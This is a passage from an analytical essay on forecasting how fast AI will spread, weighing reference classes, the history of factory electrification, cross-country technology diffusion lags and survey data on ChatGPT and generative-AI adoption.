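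Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson that year, distrusted the outside view for questions of this kind. He argued that it works well for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, because the forecaster has a dozen past examples that differ from the new case no more than they differ from each other. But someone predicting events twenty years ahead has perhaps a hundred possible reference classes, and he said that choosing one of them is "assuming your conclusion". He called the resulting exchanges "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that better suits its own case.

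Others thought Yudkowsky was too hard on reference classes. One participant in the forum discussions estimated that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best reasoning from details, because people are so poor at reasoning from details. Another joked that Yudkowsky was using a reference class too, since he had put his subject in the class of things that are best reasoned about in detail. The serious point is that a person who sets aside the record of past forecasts needs a reason to think that detailed reasoning will do better this time.

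Kokotajlo took up the question in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*. He had once been an enthusiast for the outside view, and in 2019 he had written about the research behind "superforecasting" in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It also ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training module, but the module taught the outside view together with probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid biases, so the trial could not isolate the outside view's effect.

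By 2021 he thought the phrase did more harm than good and asked people to stop using it. He had heard them apply it to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and feeling that a prediction sounded like science fiction. Only about a fifth of the uses he encountered seemed to involve a reference class. He argued that experiments had supported the use of reference classes, and that people were wrongly extending that support to these other practices. He wanted them to say "reference class", "analogy" or "trend extrapolation" and defend whichever they meant. He defined an analogy as similar to a reference class but with lower standards, in that the sample may be small and the similarities weak.

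Yudkowsky proposed a test for telling an outside view from an analogy. If the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from each other, the argument is an analogy. One reader replied that this was a difference of degree, since even a forecast of this year's Christmas shopping assumes that this year is like previous ones. Another preferred a smaller change, saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". That would improve the AI debate, where people who say "history shows" are usually relying on only one part of history.

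Kokotajlo's later arguments mostly follow his own advice about labels. *AI 2027* relies on extended trends and a model of AI research, and presents them as such. When he predicts that superintelligent systems will convert car factories to make robots, he compares the effort with wartime production, and the comparison doesn't depend on being called an outside view. In 2021 he had already classified one of the later comparisons as an "analogy", using the example of a speaker who is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species, but leans towards the species. By that classification, electricity and the arrival of a new species are both analogies, and neither camp can claim that its comparison has the authority of a base rate.

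Using the right label is the easier part of the standard. Kokotajlo also wanted anyone who invoked a class to say which class they meant and why it was the best one. His group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is less careful about this. It describes AI as apparently "the fastest-spreading technology ever", a comparison with every earlier technology that needs a defined class and a common measure of spread. The wartime comparison has a similar problem, because learning how often such conversions succeed would require looking for the failed attempts as well as the famous successes.

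### The claim that AI risk has no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor also seem inconsistent in their use of history. They wrote in 2025 that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, yet they draw on electricity, computers and the internet to forecast that AI's effects will take decades. It is unclear why past cases can support an estimate of how quickly AI will have effects but not of how dangerous it will be.

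Narayanan and Kapoor had made the argument about risk at length in an earlier essay on their website, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. It ranks events by how closely the process behind them resembles the process behind past events. The resemblance is closest for coin tosses. Car accidents come next, and a different set of past data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. The resemblance is weaker for geopolitical events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. The resemblance is weakest for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions, mass-casualty accidents and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes because none of them is evidence of whether people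 could build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They support this with a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, estimates near the top of the expert group were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the specialist group.

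In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) found a similar spread without polling anyone. His estimates of the chance of extinction from artificial general intelligence by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted reference classes. This partly confirms Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, since the analyst's choices can change the answer more than a thousandfold. Still, he concluded that the classes give a non-speculative reason for concern, and that most of them do not make extinction more likely than not.

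Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to the inconsistency is that the two forecasts concern different outcomes. No technology has exterminated humanity, but people and institutions have adopted powerful technologies many times, and they still have to learn new habits, change rules and reorganise work. Adoption is therefore a much more familiar process. They also describe the lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind", and accept that past breakthroughs can offer qualitative insights. They reject precise probabilities as a basis for public policy, particularly for policies with serious drawbacks, such as restricting the release of open AI models, and they attach no probability to their own forecast.

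This reply resolves the direct contradiction, but a qualitative insight cannot support an estimate of "decades", which is a quantity, even if a vague one. The reply also depends on human adopters continuing to set the pace. If AI came to drive its own research, as in *AI 2027*, the familiar process would no longer be relevant.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI catastrophe with nuclear war, which they do not consider speculative. The AI Futures Project objects that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. There is a base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but a forecaster who stuck to it could not raise the estimate even if a president announced on live television that he was starting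 a nuclear war.

That example is effective against the view that a base rate can stand alone, but less so against the claim that AI is harder to forecast. The AI Futures Project accepts that claim, and it too calls the difference a matter of degree. The two camps are closer on the principle than their rhetoric suggests, and disagree mainly about what a government should do when estimates vary so widely.

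### Growthers and base-raters

The AI Futures Project criticized Narayanan and Kapoor using Cowen's contrast between "growthers" and "base-raters", which comes from his Bloomberg Opinion column *How Fast Will the New Coronavirus Spread*. Cowen reported that some scientists thought COVID-19 cases were doubling about every seven days. At that rate, 1,000 cases would become about a million in ten weeks, though he noted that immunity and precautions would eventually slow the spread. He found growthers mostly among people trained in mathematics, finance and technology.

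The base-raters asked how often such disasters had happened before. SARS and Ebola had largely petered out, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were distant memories. Cowen acknowledged Tetlock's research showing that base rates often beat expert opinion, but wrote that they would have missed the financial crisis of 2008 and, as seen from 2014, the election of Donald Trump. (A fair test would also count the crashes and upsets that people predicted but that never happened.) Cowen had not decided which side was wiser, but he was growing more concerned.

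The forecasters who relied on base rates could have used them better. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about one every 25 years, so a new pandemic was unlikely in any given year. But by March 2020, a new virus was already spreading between people in several countries. Under Reichenbach's rule, a forecaster would use the narrower class of viruses that had spread that far. SARS had stopped at that stage, but the 2009 influenza had spread around the world. This class was too small to give a precise probability, but it gave no reason to think a pandemic was unlikely.

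"Base-raters" rely on past frequencies, so the label is an imperfect fit for Narayanan and Kapoor on "speculative" risk, because they deny that any useful frequencies exist for AI catastrophe. The label better suits their forecast of speed, which draws on past patterns.

The growthers had causal reasons for alarm in 2020 as well as a curve. By the forecasters' own account, these were a virulent pathogen, an outbreak already too large to contain, and a world connected by trade. Epidemiologists had seen these causes operate before. The counterpart in *AI 2027* is the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has yet seen run to superintelligence.

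### Four questions for any precedent

Before relying on a precedent, a reader can ask:

1. Is the outcome in the past case the same as the one in the forecast?
2. Did the past outcome have a cause that is also present now?
3. Who acts, and do they face similar incentives?
4. Did the writer find the case by a rule, or pick it?

As a precedent for COVID-19, SARS matches on the outcome being forecast, which was how far a virus would spread, but not on the cause. People with SARS were most infectious once they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them, while people with COVID-19 often infected others before they had symptoms. The health authorities were much the same, but with COVID-19 they also needed the cooperation of people who felt well. SARS probably came to mind because it was recent, which is a weak reason to choose a precedent.

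In comparisons with AI, the outcome needs the most careful definition, because "speed" may mean how fast people sign up for a product, how fast the product raises output, or how fast the technology improves. The actors also vary, from consumers to armies. In the comparison with a more capable species, the actor is the AI itself, so anyone making that comparison must first argue that AI will pursue its own aims.

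Even a rule for choosing cases can bias the choice. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". They searched the literature, asked experts with different viewpoints to nominate cases, and screened the nominations against stated criteria. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". The word "alarm" shows one way that wording can bias such a search. Someone trying to recall earlier alarms will tend to think of false ones, whereas someone trying to recall earlier scientific warnings about pollution may think of the ozone layer. Rules for choosing AI precedents such as "technologies that took decades to pay off" and "products that spread within months" have the same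 defect, because both select cases by how they turned out. A fair rule would use a feature that was visible in advance, as in the earlier example of the ten technologies.

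## Electricity and the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. Owners of steam-powered factories had arranged their buildings, machines and routines around a single engine. A visitor in 1880 could have seen that a new source of power would fit badly into such a factory, and this poor fit could plausibly cause delay. Electrification is therefore a fair precedent for AI if firms that adopt AI must also reorganise.

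In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economist Paul David (1990) used this history to help explain why measured productivity was growing slowly even though microelectronics was advancing rapidly. He compared the computer with the electric motor in 1900. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting by then, and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The comparison gave readers a reason to expect that the gains from computers were still to come. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but slowed again after about a decade.

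### From one engine to many motors

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change to electric power using reports by engineers and factory owners who lived through it. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room.

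Factories probably began to drive machinery with electricity in 1883. Many early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change.

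Other firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft. By 1892, General Electric had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in its works at Schenectady, New York, and could switch off any idle workshop. Grouping machines also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 a wheel company in Connecticut built a factory with workshops in six wings, where the machines would have been very awkward to drive with belts from a shaft in the main building.

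The last step was to put a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. The shafts disappeared, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel under the clear ceiling, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights because they no longer carried heavy shafting. Single-storey plants became more attractive, since nobody needed to stack the floors close to an engine. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building.

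Saving energy was a minor benefit of electric drive. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel accounted for only about 0.5–3% of production costs. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Manufacturers who had switched to electric drive often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from engineering meetings, where enthusiasts were probably over-represented, so an average factory may have gained less.

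The national figures that Devine compiled show how far productivity gains lagged behind the spread of electric motors. In the two productivity columns, 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
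| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Between 1909 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled, while output per hour rose by only 12%. In the following decade, output per hour rose by 72%, as factories made 64% more goods with 5% fewer hours of work. Measured by the motors' share of power, electrification was half complete in 1919, before most of the productivity gain had occurred.

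Devine links the surge to unit drive, which he thinks became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on its use, so he inferred the date from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. The timing fits, but it cannot prove that electricity was responsible, because assembly lines and new management methods were spreading in the same years. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, tests the link more closely using records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Damron reports that manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This makes it more likely that electricity contributed to the national surge, though data from one state cannot show how much.

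### Four causes of delay

The forty-year delay between Edison's power station and the productivity surge had several causes, and not all of them apply to software delivered over an existing network.

Cost slowed factories' adoption of electricity at first. In 1891 a large factory could drive its machines more cheaply with steam. According to ETHW's *How They Won the Market*, a history of electric motors, electric drives could compete in such factories only if they did something steam could not easily do. Cheap electricity came later, with steam turbines and large central stations. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of it.

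An office that wants to use AI skips most of this wait, because it already has computers and an internet connection and can rent a model by the month. AI developers still have to build data centres, and a shortage of computing power could make heavy use expensive. But the office is like a factory that buys electricity from a utility, which few American factories could do in 1890.

Factory owners were also reluctant to scrap equipment that worked. Devine found that utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own electricity than with firms putting up new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962. This obstacle is much weaker for AI, because a firm can add a chatbot without throwing anything away. It still matters where the new system has to replace an old one, such as the decades-old programs that many banks use to run their accounts.

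Redesigning the machines took longer than the motors did. Toolmakers had built their machines to be driven by a belt, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. An engineer at a meeting that year called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools". A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. The cheapest and simplest motors, which ran on alternating current, could not easily change speed, so they suited specialised machines that factories were only beginning to adopt.

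Business software has a similar problem, because most of it is designed for a person to read a screen, make a judgement and press a button. Before an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) can take over, the firm has to decide which records the agent may open, who checks its work and who answers for its mistakes. Programmers can rewrite code faster than toolmakers could redesign a lathe, but that does not speed up the decisions about checking and responsibility.

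Many manufacturers did not know how to use electricity well, and buying motors was not enough to make them more productive. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and plan the installation free of charge. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still found it difficult to choose between group and individual motors without knowing all the operating conditions. Managers adopting AI today can learn from other firms' experience far more quickly. But someone still has to work out how each kind of firm should use it, because a law firm and a warehouse need different arrangements, as a textile mill and a machine shop did.

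Redesign and missing know-how therefore remain serious obstacles for AI, while the cost of power and the value of old equipment matter much less. This is a good reason not to apply electricity's forty-year delay directly to AI. After about 1914, American utilities had more generating capacity than all other industrial establishments combined. Counting from then, the productivity surge began about five years later and was far advanced after fifteen. That starting point is too favourable to AI, since engineers had already spent three decades learning what motors could do. The factory case is compatible with a delay of either fifteen or forty years. David's *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer treatment of the comparison, stressed that such transitions are contingent and path-dependent, which also counts against a fixed timetable.

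Before 1870, many manufacturers switched from water power to steam, and Devine notes that they did so without the kind of change in factory design that electricity later brought. The steam engine turned the same sort of shafts as the water wheel. Owners chose it because it saved money, or because they wanted to build away from a river and run in all seasons. A reference class of "new sources of factory power" would include both switches, but only the switch to electricity involved a long reorganisation. The comparison with electricity is therefore strongest for uses of AI that require firms to rearrange their work. When AI only takes over one step, as the steam engine took over from the water wheel, it may spread faster but change less.

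### How typical electricity was

Economists had collected data on the spread of technologies long before this debate, mainly to explain why some countries are richer than others. Their work can show whether Narayanan and Kapoor chose an unusually slow case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The version published in 2010 put the average at 45 years.

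The researchers inferred when each country started using a technology from the shape of its growth curve. Use usually grows fast at first and then slows, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started late. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent, the method gives a starting date of 1813 for the United States, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. It produced plausible and precise dates for about two thirds of the country-technology pairs they tried.

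Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied a similar method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Their average lag was 42 years, and electricity's was 47. Sorting all 25 technologies by date of invention, and averaging the lags within each group, gives this picture:

| Date of invention | Number of technologies | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
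| 1779–1840 | 6 | 79 years |
| 1855–1892 | 6 | 49 years |
| 1903–1931 | 6 | 37 years |
| 1950–1983 | 7 | 13 years |

Electricity was thus slightly slower than the sample as a whole and typical of its own period. The telephone took 49 years, the car 36 and the tractor 57. On this measure, the charge that Narayanan and Kapoor picked an outlier is wrong. They could have chosen slower precedents, such as steam and motor ships, at 110 years, or mechanised spinning, at 130. But electricity is an old technology, and newer ones have reached most countries much sooner. Personal computers took 14 years and the internet 6.

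The trend towards shorter adoption lags began before digital products. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, with nearly the same slope before and after 1950. They added that this could not continue forever. At that rate, the lag would fall from 14 years for the personal computer, invented in 1973, to zero for a technology invented in about 2006. Comin and Mestieri instead fitted a percentage decline, in which the lag fell by about 1% for each year later that a technology was invented. Extending their line to a technology invented in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release, gives a lag of about eight years.

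That extrapolation is fragile because it runs almost forty years past the newest invention in their sample and depends on the date chosen for AI's invention. Someone who dated AI from the first neural networks of the 1950s would conclude that it had already taken more than sixty years to arrive. Part of the trend may also be an artefact. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so a technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than twenty years. Finally, the averages leave out inventions that never spread.

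*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), an update by economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, added six technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with 49 for electricity. Fourth-generation mobile networks took only 2 years. The exceptions to the trend include solar power, which took 56 years from the invention of the silicon cell in 1954, and electric cars, which took 37 from a 1973 prototype. A recent invention can therefore spread slowly, especially if people must wait for equipment to become cheap. The mobile figures also count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, so they measure deployment, which is the fastest part of the process.

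These lags do not show how typical the delay in the factories was, because an adoption lag ends at roughly the start of the period Devine describes. The researchers date electricity from the New York power station that opened in 1882, so the United States had the technology almost as soon as it was invented. American manufacturers then waited some forty years for the main gain in productivity. To learn whether that second wait was normal, one would need to measure it for many technologies, and the internet's short adoption lag does not measure it.

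Comin and Mestieri estimate that people in the average non-Western country used a technology at 47% of the Western level, after allowing for the later start. The gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries shrank over two centuries, but the gap in intensity of use grew. In their model, this growing gap accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. Early arrival therefore does not guarantee heavy use, which has large economic effects. Because the figures compare countries, they do not show how long a rich country takes to move from light to heavy use.

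### The internet and the next bottleneck

The internet, Narayanan's other main precedent, is closer to AI in form because it also delivers information to people who already have desks and computers. In his World Bank slides, he observes that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which "would have sounded crazy at the beginning", but he judges its effect on productivity to have been small. The internet devastated some professions and assisted people in the vast majority of jobs. These changes took a few decades. He expects generative AI to become just as common in knowledge work.

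A bottleneck can explain why a tool that everyone uses doesn't make work much faster. People can look up a fact perhaps ten times as fast as they could in a library, but they do not write ten times as many reports. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them looking things up. If looking things up becomes ten times faster, the same work takes 32.8 hours, so the analyst can produce about 22% more in a full week. Even instant look-up would raise the gain only to 25%, because interviews, meetings and writing would take as long as before.

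The result depends on how much of the work the tool speeds up. If AI made 36 of the 40 hours ten times faster, the same work would take 7.6 hours and the analyst could produce about five times as much. More than half of the remaining time would go to the four hours that AI had not sped up. If AI could do that part too, no human step would remain to slow the work. Strong AGI, as the two camps defined it, could do virtually all of the work. The internet is therefore a good precedent for tools that help with part of a job, but not for a system that can do the whole job. Its measured effect on productivity also understates its benefit, because the statistics miss much of the value of free services.

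A calculation of this kind assumes that someone can list everything a job involves. Narayanan uses radiology to question that assumption. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists after those five years, and Narayanan's slides cite projections that the profession will grow for decades, though such projections can also be wrong. He does not attribute the projected growth to any identified skill at which radiologists are better than AI, and suggests that "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks".

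### Faster tasks and finished work

AI could run into the same limit in law. It can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. He separates legal work that processes information, such as summarising, translating and searching documents, from work that calls for judgement, such as crafting an argument. If AI speeds up only the information processing, the work that calls for judgement will still take lawyers as long as before. They also have to check the AI's output, because language models sometimes invent facts.

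Programming has a similar structure. AI can write code quickly, but a software firm also has to test the code, review it and decide what to build. If those steps take as long as before, programmers will produce much more code but only somewhat more finished software. Counting lines of code would then overstate the gain, as counting motors would have in 1919.

Narayanan estimates in his slides that the use of generative AI found in the 2024 survey of American adults would raise labour productivity across the economy by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. This implies a gain of 25% for each hour in which people use AI, so the total is small mainly because they use it for a small share of their working hours. The estimate assumes that time saved on a task becomes extra output, which a bottleneck could prevent. It predates the widespread use of agents and is probably out of date.

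If the use of AI grows much faster than output, the pattern will resemble American manufacturing before 1919, when factories were quickly adding electric motors but output per hour was rising slowly. The resemblance would not prove that a surge in productivity was coming, because the same gap would appear whether the technology's benefits were a year away or it never became very useful.

### When the technology can reorganise the work

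Forecasters with short timelines can accept most of this history and still reject the conclusion, because AI may be able to redesign work around itself. If missing know-how is one of the main causes of delay, a capable AI system could do for every small firm what Detroit Edison's engineers did for manufacturers, at a far lower price. It could also rewrite the old software that would otherwise slow its adoption.

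This reply is strong on know-how and the technical part of redesign. It is weaker on the decisions that managers, staff and regulators have to make, such as whose job will change and who is liable for an error, because a good plan does not give anyone the authority to carry it out. The forecasters expect superintelligent systems to overcome this kind of resistance too, but that assumes capabilities whose arrival is in dispute. Until such systems exist, AI can shorten the reorganisation, but the reorganisation will still be necessary.

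The forecasters' other reply is that AI laboratories can use their own systems at once. This holds up well against the delays that Devine described, because only one of the four causes, the cost of power, has a close equivalent in the laboratories. Researchers need scarce computing power for their experiments, so even if an AI system writes code ten times faster, they may still have to wait for results.

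General Electric's history supports their point about who adopts first. The company made motors, and its Schenectady works was probably the first large plant to drive its machines in groups, many years ahead of most of its customers. The national surge in productivity came about three decades later. So a supplier can reorganise quickly while the rest of the economy takes much longer. But better motors did little to speed up the invention of the next motor, whereas the forecasters expect better AI to speed up AI research. The history of the factory therefore provides little evidence about how fast AI could improve inside a laboratory. It is better evidence of how long other firms would take to benefit, at least while people still have to reorganise the work.

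## ChatGPT's growth and what user counts measure

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have often cited its growth as evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a human assistant, that people can fit it into their work with almost no effort. A lawyer, for example, can consult it much as they would a paralegal. The group says that millions of people therefore use AI voluntarily, often against company policy, and that it "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever".

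The forecasters support this with surveys of doctors, lawyers and programmers. Most of the survey figures measure whether people use AI at all, and few measure how much they use it.

### The first 100 million users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) puts the number at over 300 million in December 2024. By September 2026, it had reached 1.2 billion.

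In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months the most misleading evidence of rapid adoption. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, with Spotify, which initially required an invitation, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They also argue that the early users were curious people responding to publicity. A year later, they write, ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users, so its growth had slowed.

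ChatGPT's user growth did slow, but it later sped up again. ChatGPT gained about 50 million users a month at launch, 15 million a month between November 2023 and December 2024, and 43 million a month from then until September 2026. The comparison is rough because the launch figure was an outside estimate of monthly users, while the later figures count weekly users. When Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide in September 2025, the figure of 300 million was already nine months old. They stopped at 200 million, so they were also selective about when to end their account.

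Narayanan and Kapoor's better example is Threads, a social network that Meta launched in July 2023. Meta reported 100 million sign-ups within five days, far faster than ChatGPT. But people could join with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people, so Meta was drawing on a huge audience it already had. Use fell steeply within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor call Threads "something of a dud". That verdict was out of date, since Meta had announced more than 400 million monthly users in August 2025. The speed of the sign-ups did not indicate how many people would use Threads later.

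Unlike some other AI products, ChatGPT had no such network to draw on, so its early growth is better evidence of demand. Bick and colleagues found that in late 2024, 17% of American adults used Google's Gemini and 14% used AI inside existing software such as Microsoft's. Some of these people may have tried AI mainly because a company added it to a program they already used.

### Doctors, lawyers and programmers

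The forecasters write that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. The number comes from a 2024 poll by Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, and Sermo, a social network for physicians. They polled 107 physicians, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). Only physicians who already used general-purpose language models could take part, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), so the poll cannot show what share of all doctors used these models for clinical decisions. If half of all doctors used such models at the time, 76% of that half would be 38% of the profession. Of the respondents, 97% said they checked the answers in some way.

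Other surveys found much lower use. Digital Health's *One in five GPs using AI tools in clinical practice* gives that figure for British general practitioners in February 2024, though its sample of about 1,000 was not random either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Alexander says 76% feels right to him as a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, but doctors there may well be unusually keen on new software.

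For lawyers, the forecasters quote a LawSites headline, *AI Adoption by Legal Professionals Jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024). The figures come from an annual report by Clio, which sells software to law firms. Clio's *Highlights from the Legal Trends Report* gives the 19% as the share of law firms using AI in 2023 and the 79% as the share of surveyed legal professionals using it "in some capacity" in 2024. If Clio counted firms in one year and people in the next, part of the jump came from the change of unit. The 1,028 people in the later survey included paralegals and administrators. Only 25% reported wide or universal adoption, and 34% of adopters described theirs as minimal, according to Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI*. Litify, another software vendor, reported a much lower figure in *47% of Legal Professionals Are Now Using AI* (2024). AI use among lawyers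 probably rose quickly, but a 60-point jump in one year is doubtful.

The figure for programmers is the best supported. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 61.8% of 60,907 respondents answered yes to "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" and another 13.8% planned to start soon. The forecasters report both numbers correctly. Respondents volunteer for this survey, mostly after seeing it on Stack Overflow's website, so they may not represent all programmers, a limitation noted in Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*.

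The 2024 question did not measure how often programmers used AI. Stack Overflow added frequency the following year, and 47% of respondents to the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) said they used AI tools daily. Daily use of AI agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Programmers have therefore moved from trying AI to relying on it within a few years. The surveys of doctors and lawyers do not show whether those professions have done the same.

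### Employees and their employers

Surveys find that AI use is much more common among workers than among firms, which fits the forecasters' claim that AI has mostly bypassed institutions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only about 18% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey had adopted AI by the end of that year.

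Much of this gap could arise without any employee defying a manager, because the Census figure counts a shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 as one firm each. If one firm with 910 workers adopts AI and nine firms with ten workers each do not, only 10% of the firms have adopted it, but 91% of the workers are employed by an adopter. TechInformed reports that a third survey, of senior executives, found that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. Executives may also not know what their staff do, or may not think occasional use is worth mentioning.

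In late 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. Adoption measured with the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Measured with the new question, it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). More businesses count as users under the broader question, so the 18% is not a continuation of the earlier series.

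Workers brought earlier technologies into the office too. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box, who recalls that employees in the early 2010s disliked their firms' document software, signed up for Box on their own and used it at work. IT departments had little part in this for perhaps the first couple of years. AI may now be following the same sequence, since Gallup found that adoption by organisations grew sharply in the second quarter of 2026 after lagging behind individual use. This kind of spread is faster than a hospital's purchase of a sepsis tool, but it is not unique to AI.

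### The comparison with the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming designed their survey to compare AI with earlier technologies. In 1984 the US government asked workers, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" In August and November 2024, the economists asked more than 10,000 adults aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

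After two years, 39% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three. But AI's lead over the PC came almost entirely from use outside work, where 34% used AI and 5% used computers. At work, 27% of employees used AI after two years, and 25% used computers after three.

Some of AI's advantage comes from its price. The basic IBM PC cost over $1,500 in 1981, whereas ChatGPT was free. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption at work therefore does not imply equal benefits, because people will try a free product that helps them only slightly. They add that a low price may help AI spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the comparison ignores cost, but AI's low price is real, and there is no reason to exclude it from a forecast of how fast AI will spread.

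The comparison also depends on the starting dates, which Bick and colleagues chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would mean that computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers. The 1984 question also covered any computer, including terminals connected to mainframes, which offices had used long before the IBM PC. Starting with the IBM PC and including these older machines both make the PC's adoption look faster than it was. OpenAI had sold access to an earlier language model since 2020, so counting from then would make AI adoption look slower.

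The economists found little sign that online volunteers were keener on technology than other people. A second online survey put use at 41%. The Pew Research Center, which recruited people by post and included some without internet access, found that 27% of working-age adults had used ChatGPT by February 2024, close to the 29% in the economists' later survey.

The survey has since become quarterly. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* puts the share of adults who use generative AI at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The internet took seven years to reach 60%, about twice as long as generative AI. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts the share of employees who use it for work at 33.3% and 45.2% in the same two quarters.

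These series start higher than the August 2024 figures in the original version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which were 39.4% of adults and 28.0% of employees. Comparing the old 39% with the new 62% therefore exaggerates the growth by about five percentage points. Reducing the latest figure for employees in the same proportion gives 38%, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is still well above the PC's 25% after three years, so AI now appears to be ahead of the PC at work too.

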